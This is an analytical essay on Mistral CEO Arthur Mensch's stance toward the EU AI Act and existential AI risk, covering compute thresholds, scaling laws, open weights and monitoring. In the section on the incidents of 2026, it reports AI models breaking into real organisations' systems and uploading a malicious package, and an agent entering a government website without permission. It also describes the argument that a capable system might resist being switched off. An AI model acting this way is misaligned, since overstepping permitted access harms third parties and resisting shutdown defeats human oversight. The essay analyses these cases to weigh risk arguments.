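The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Negotiators had considered thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁶. A company can argue that its model is safe despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold, or designate a model below it as a systemic risk for other reasons, such as its number of business users.

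Mistral 7B has 7 billion parameters. Assuming Mistral trained it on 8 trillion tokens, the approximation *C* ≈ 6*ND* gives 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.4 × 10²³ operations. That is about one-thirtieth of the upper tier's threshold, which Mistral would have needed some 240 trillion tokens to reach. Because the model's weights were also open, it would have needed only the copyright policy and the training summary. On the same assumption, it would have exceeded the threshold of roughly 10²³ operations above which Hacker suggested banning fully open releases.

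Mensch objected to compute thresholds, and his work on Chinchilla partly supports him, since it showed that compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* predicts that the threshold will become less useful as developers make smaller models more capable. The threshold's advantage is that a company can estimate compute before training starts but can test capabilities only afterwards.

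The threshold matters more to Mistral now. A model that used a trillion parameters for every token would cross it after only 1.7 trillion tokens of training. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts in the calculation. If Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, used 50 billion at a time, it would cross the threshold after about 33 trillion tokens. CEPS (2026) points out that publishing the weights brings no relief above the threshold.

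The Act was better for Mistral than Parliament's position of June 2023. Mistral didn't have to bring in independent experts to help reduce the risks of a model like Mistral 7B, and Hacker called the minimum standards "a tiger too toothless". But Mistral didn't get what Mensch had asked for in his statement, because the Act regulates models as well as uses. The training summary also concerns the information that Mistral most wants to protect, and Mensch said soon afterwards that the Act should not force him to reveal business secrets.

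### Mistral's position since the deal

In early 2024 Mensch told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us". In the interview summarised by TubeGraph, he said that Mistral already evaluated and documented its models, though he still considered the rules an "ill-directed burden". *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that a year later he thought the Act had come too early and focused too much on technology but was "in a workable state". He saw Europe's fragmented market as a bigger problem.

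Four months after that, Mistral signed an open letter asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years. Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML signed too, as MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) reports. The request fits badly with Mensch's claim that Mistral was already doing most of what the Act required, though a company can find a law workable and still want more time. The letter came a month before the duties for general-purpose models took effect, and the Commission didn't pause them. Mistral then signed the voluntary code of practice, which gives model makers a way to show that they comply.

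Its requests have since become more technical. In its 2026 policy paper, Mistral AI asks the EU to remove overlaps between the AI Act and other digital laws, define the systemic-risk thresholds clearly, and have standards and guidelines ready before new rules apply. It also asks for model developers to have access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out products under supervision. These proposals assume that models will be regulated. In August 2026 Mistral registered to lobby on Germany's law implementing the Act, aiming to keep bureaucracy low, according to the Bundestag lobby register's *Nationale Umsetzung AI Act* (2026).

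Mensch still says responsibility lies with whoever uses a model. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he says Mistral has a duty to advise the French armed forces on how reliable its tools are, but no right to tell them what to do with the technology, because they have a democratic legitimacy that a company lacks. He also calls Europe's regulation heavier than its rivals', but spends much more time on electricity, public contracts and the single market. O told the same inquiry that the main obstacle for European AI companies was money. His warning that the Act could kill Mistral has not come true, though the law that passed was lighter than the version he warned about.

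The EU has since loosened parts of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying some of its rules, which the European consumer organisation BEUC criticised as deregulation that would mostly benefit Big Tech, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). The main change was to delay the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027. Talks broke down in the spring, as The EU AI Act Newsletter reported, but negotiators reached a deal in May. The rules for models already apply while many of the rules for uses do not, which is almost the reverse of what Mensch asked for in 2023.

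The May deal also eased the rules for "small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited revenue or assets. Mistral had about 1,000 employees by then, too many to qualify. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office alone will supervise AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so Mistral will answer to the same office for its models and many of its products.

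Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, a rule that bears directly on Mensch's argument. Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which draws on leaked drafts, indicates that the ban can reach systems made for other purposes if this use is reasonably foreseeable. The maker of such a system may not be able to defend itself by blaming the user for the harm.

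## Why does Mensch reject existential risk, and how well does his case hold up?

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Mensch dismisses it. In 2024 he mostly argued that AI is a tool like other software and that people who expect more are imagining a god, but by 2026 he was talking more about the companies that warn of this risk.

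Most people who take the risk seriously expect the danger to come from future systems, which may be much more capable than people and have aims that nobody fully controls. A system can achieve almost any aim more easily if it keeps running and gains resources, so it might resist being switched off even without any hostility to humans. RTL's *Elle pourrait tous nous tuer d'ici la fin de la décennie* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a 27-year-old British researcher accused OpenAI and Anthropic of building systems that could become uncontrollable by the end of the decade. Numerama's *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment provoquer la disparition de l'humanité ?* (2026), an article by The Conversation, also describes scenarios in which AI helps someone make biological weapons or contributes to a nuclear war. It suggests that the most credible danger may be slower damage to society through unemployment,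 disinformation and division.

### What he said during the AI Act debate

In autumn 2023 Mensch was arguing about what the law should regulate, which is a separate question from whether AI could destroy humanity. The passage of his November statement quoted by Willison (2023), which compares models to the C language, doesn't mention extinction. Someone who fears extinction could agree with all of it, perhaps because they prefer an international treaty to an EU product law, and people who find extinction absurd could still want rules for models because of biased answers or bomb instructions. Mensch wrote that nothing in the models' behaviour justified new rules, but he was describing the models of 2023.

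He also attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that month, according to a photo caption in *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI* (Hogg, 2024). The governments there signed a declaration warning that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. Company heads didn't sign it, so his attendance is little evidence of his views.

At a French Senate hearing, which the Sénat dates to 22 May 2024, Mensch talked about a different danger, that of leaving "the keys to this technology" to four large companies. In the excerpts in French Tech Journal's *Spotlight Interview*, he says he founded Mistral as an alternative to this, and that developers should be able to build the values they choose into a model. That is a good answer to the worry that a few American companies will choose everyone's values, but it doesn't protect against a developer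 who chooses bad ones.

Mensch dismissed AGI and the risks of open models most plainly in April and May 2024, months after negotiators had agreed on the Act, so denying existential risk doesn't seem to have been central to his campaign against regulating models.

### AGI as a religion

In April 2024 Mensch told the New York Times that the technology industry's fascination with AGI was "very religious". "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God," he said, adding that he was a strong atheist and so didn't believe in AGI. Hogg's report of the remarks for Fortune also cited Elon Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Demis Hassabis, who ran the laboratory Mensch had left, also thought AGI was only a few years away.

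Some talk about AGI sounds religious, and Mensch was right to be suspicious of it. But his atheism is relevant only if AGI has to be something like a god, and AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Human brains already do that work, and an atheist presumably thinks they do it by physical means. One can still doubt that language models will ever do it as well, but supporting that doubt takes an argument about how language models work, and Mensch's remark doesn't contain one.

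It is also hard to tell where he expects progress to stop. In the same interview he said that workers would have to retrain within about two years, faster than in earlier technological revolutions. In May 2026 he told a French parliamentary inquiry that AI moves intelligence "from labour to capital and machines", according to the Assemblée nationale. He expected European companies to spend the equivalent of a tenth of their wage bills on AI within three or four years. Someone can believe all this and still think that AGI is impossible, but not that AI is mostly hype.

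### Predictable capabilities

In May 2024 TIME asked Mensch whether he could imagine noticing a capability in a model that would make him decide not to release it openly, or at all. "Not in the foreseeable future," he said. "The models we build have predictable capabilities."

The best evidence for this is in his own work. The Chinchilla paper includes a formula for a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token in a text:

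*L* = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28

*N* and *D* are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. Developers can fit a formula like this to small models and estimate the loss of a much larger one before they pay to train it. Engineers can rarely forecast performance this well for something they understand so poorly.

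But people fear what a model can do, which is hard to work out from its loss. The formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher, which DeepMind trained on 300 billion tokens, and about 1.94 for the smaller Chinchilla, which it trained on 1.4 trillion. No one could have worked out from that small difference alone that Chinchilla would answer about 68% of the questions correctly on a large multi-subject exam while Gopher managed 60%. Working out whether either model could help someone write malware would be harder still.

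Researchers disagree about how serious this gap is. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which models scored close to chance until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. They concluded that extrapolating from smaller models could not predict such abilities. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* lists such research among the reasons calls for regulation became more urgent.

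Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a model has to get five digits right to solve a sum. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 50% to 90%, its share of correct sums goes from about 3% (0.5⁵) to 59% (0.9⁵), which looks like a sudden new ability. This reply only partly helps Mensch. To see the improvement coming, a developer has to know which test to run and score it finely enough, which they can't do for a danger they haven't thought of.

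Tay and Yogatama, who left Google in the same period as Mensch, both co-wrote the 2022 paper, which takes a different view of predictability from his. Mensch therefore can't speak for the group. But the paper isn't about extinction, and we can't infer from it what either of them thinks about existential risk.

Mensch made a narrower claim at the parliamentary hearing in May 2026, when deputies asked him about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. He said that for six months models at every company had been getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws, in a "linear and predictable" way. He added that Mistral's models could find all the flaws credited to Mythos.

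*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviewed the public evidence and partly agreed with him. Epoch's researchers were unsure that Mythos brought much practical gain in finding flaws, but they judged its ability to exploit them a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend. Mistral's result may also be less impressive than it sounds, since a flaw is easier to find once somebody has announced it. And a capability can still reach a dangerous level when it rises predictably. If every company reaches that level at the same time, it becomes harder to control who has the capability.

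Mensch took the capability seriously when he discussed French independence. He told the deputies that France could not let Mythos scan its army's code, because the resulting dependence would be impossible to undo.

### The incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet (Anthropic, 2026, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*). One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning that the models acted against what their developers wanted. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.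 Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

Constantin (2026) reports in *A cover for the negligence* that in September an OpenAI agent, a model that takes actions on a computer by itself, got into an Australian government website without permission. On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that the model didn't meet its safety standards.

The next day Mensch told CNBC that agents with a lot of tools can "do things that you do not expect". This is consistent with what he told TIME only if he meant in 2024 that one can predict what a model is *able* to do, and in 2026 that one can't always predict what it *will* do. That distinction is sensible, but it undermines his original argument, which offered predictable capabilities as a reason not to worry about releasing a model. Anthropic knew that its models could break into computers and was testing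 that ability, but it didn't expect them to break into real ones.

The incidents support part of the argument for existential risk. They are evidence that a capable system can cause harm nobody asked for when it misjudges its situation, and that careful developers can fail to foresee it. They don't show that AI is likely to cause human extinction. The models were carrying out tasks that people had given them, and a human mistake had let them out. They weren't trying to escape control or gain power. The argument for extinction also depends on much more capable systems that keep pursuing harmful aims and that people can't stop.

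### Open release as a safety measure

Mensch told TIME that open source was the only way people had found to govern software collectively, as they had done with operating systems and cybersecurity. He said the safest technologies are open ones. "I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models," he concluded. "I only see benefits."

Open-source software is often safer because many people can read the code, find flaws and publish fixes. Some of this carries over to open-weight models. Outside researchers can study them in ways that a closed API doesn't allow, and no single company can cut off access or quietly change a model. But a model's weights are billions of numbers, which even experts can't read the way they read code.

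A model is also harder to fix than an operating system. Users of an operating system want its flaws repaired because those flaws expose them to attack. If a model's flaw is that it can help its user make a weapon, the user is the attacker and has no reason to install a safer version. The company can't recall the old one. Philipp Hacker, writing in Verfassungsblog (2023), took Mistral's latest model as a sign that developers were making small models more powerful, which would put such abilities on cheaper machines.

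Openness may still be the better policy for most models. Mistral 7B didn't cause a catastrophe, and letting three companies control all advanced AI would carry its own dangers, including some that people who worry about existential risk take seriously. But Mensch said that there were no risks, which is much harder to defend than saying that the benefits outweigh them, particularly for future models whose abilities nobody knows yet.

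### Rivals' motives

By 2026 Mensch was questioning the motives of those giving the warnings. At the May hearing he said that an American competitor was very good at "fear marketing". In June he argued that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation simply to stop competitors from catching up, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). In September Mistral accused some companies of using the calls for a slowdown to strengthen their market position, as Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026) reports.

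His economic point is reasonable. He told the French deputies that Mistral can afford the five people it employs on compliance, but a new start-up could not. Others also suspect the American laboratories' motives. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told technology companies to stop pretending that their wish to slow down was "purely altruistic".

A company can profit from a true warning, though. Suppose someone puts the chance of a serious danger at 10%, and thinks a laboratory would have a 90% chance of warning about it if it were real and an 80% chance if it weren't. After hearing the warning, they should raise their estimate to about 11%. The laboratory's commercial interest makes its warning nearly worthless as evidence, but that interest is no reason to lower the estimate below 10%. Mensch needs evidence about AI to justify a lower estimate, and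 his competitors' business plans don't provide it.

Marketing also does not explain some of what happened. OpenAI gave up the revenue from a finished model when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, although it may have gained some trust. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September said that AI laboratories were "gambling with our lives", a criticism unlikely to help Anthropic attract customers.

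Warnings also come from outside the companies. During the AI Act dispute, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most influential researchers in the field, signed a letter calling for binding safety rules for foundation models. Bengio is a university professor, and Hinton had left Google earlier that year. Gary Marcus also signed, though he has long argued that language models are less capable than their makers say, so one can want such rules without believing the industry's grandest forecasts.

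Mensch has interests of his own, since Mistral has to keep up with larger companies and a binding slowdown would leave it behind. Mistral also sells itself as the supplier that Washington can't switch off. The American government gave that pitch a large boost when it restricted access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals*. Hogg suggested in 2024 that Mensch's wish for light regulation might partly explain why he played down the dangers. The Future of Life Institute supposed in 2023 that France, Germany and Italy were trying to protect companies like Mistral. All of this may be true, but it doesn't refute Mensch's argument, just as his accusations against Anthropic don't refute Anthropic's.

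In June, Mensch had treated the warnings as a way to keep out competition. In the September CNBC interview, he said the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors", accusing them of carelessness with something that needed care. If he is right about the negligence, the case for enforceable safety rules is stronger, because it would mean that some of the leading companies can't be trusted to take precautions without them.

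### Monitoring without a slowdown

Mensch's alternative is to contain agents while continuing to build better ones. Slashdot's *Mistral CEO Says US AI Safety Debate Masks Competitors' 'Negligence'* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC, "You need to have the right monitoring in place." He said that Mistral supplies monitoring systems to the businesses it works with. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged laboratories that month to improve their models more slowly, but CNBC reported that Mistral has no plans to slow down.

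Mistral also tries to keep people in charge of important decisions. Mensch told the French deputies that about ten designers there work on how people and machines interact. He admitted that this is difficult because people are a little lazy, and the more a machine does for them, the less they think. In the same answer, he said France must deploy AI in autonomous military systems because Russia's army uses it heavily in drones. Many researchers worry about this kind of situation, in which each side can have a sound reason to hand more decisions to machines even if both would prefer that neither did.

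Monitoring is a sensible response to the incidents of 2026, and companies that deploy agents should use it. But it protects only customers who want it. Mensch told TIME in 2024 that Mistral gives some customers its software "and then we disappear from the loop". Mistral launched Large 4 a week after the CNBC interview, and anyone who downloads the model's weights can run it without monitoring.

Bengio, Hinton and Marcus signed the letter to oppose the three governments' plan for self-regulation, but its argument applies here too. They argued that "even a single unsafe model could cause risks to public safety", according to The Innovator's *News In Context*, so voluntary good behaviour by most companies is not enough. If 20 developers each had an independent 2% chance of releasing a disastrous model, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. The 2% is invented,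 and the real figure could be far lower. Even good precautions at Mistral would do little to reduce the risk from the other 19 developers.

Mensch played down the apocalyptic risks again in an October interview with the radio station France Inter, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). He said Mistral was only "a few months" from catching up with the American giants and that Large 4 could work on a task for hours.

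Mensch seemed more worried about Europe giving up on frontier AI. In an essay of 15 October, "Build or surrender", he called it "a fundamental mistake" to leave the most advanced models to the United States and China, and five days later he warned that Europe would be left with "leftovers". *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mistral plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year. If Mensch is right about how quickly Mistral is catching up, it may soon have a model as capable as the ones that broke into real systems during Anthropic's tests. He would then have to decide whether to publish the weights, and in 2024 he couldn't foresee any capability that would stop him from doing so.
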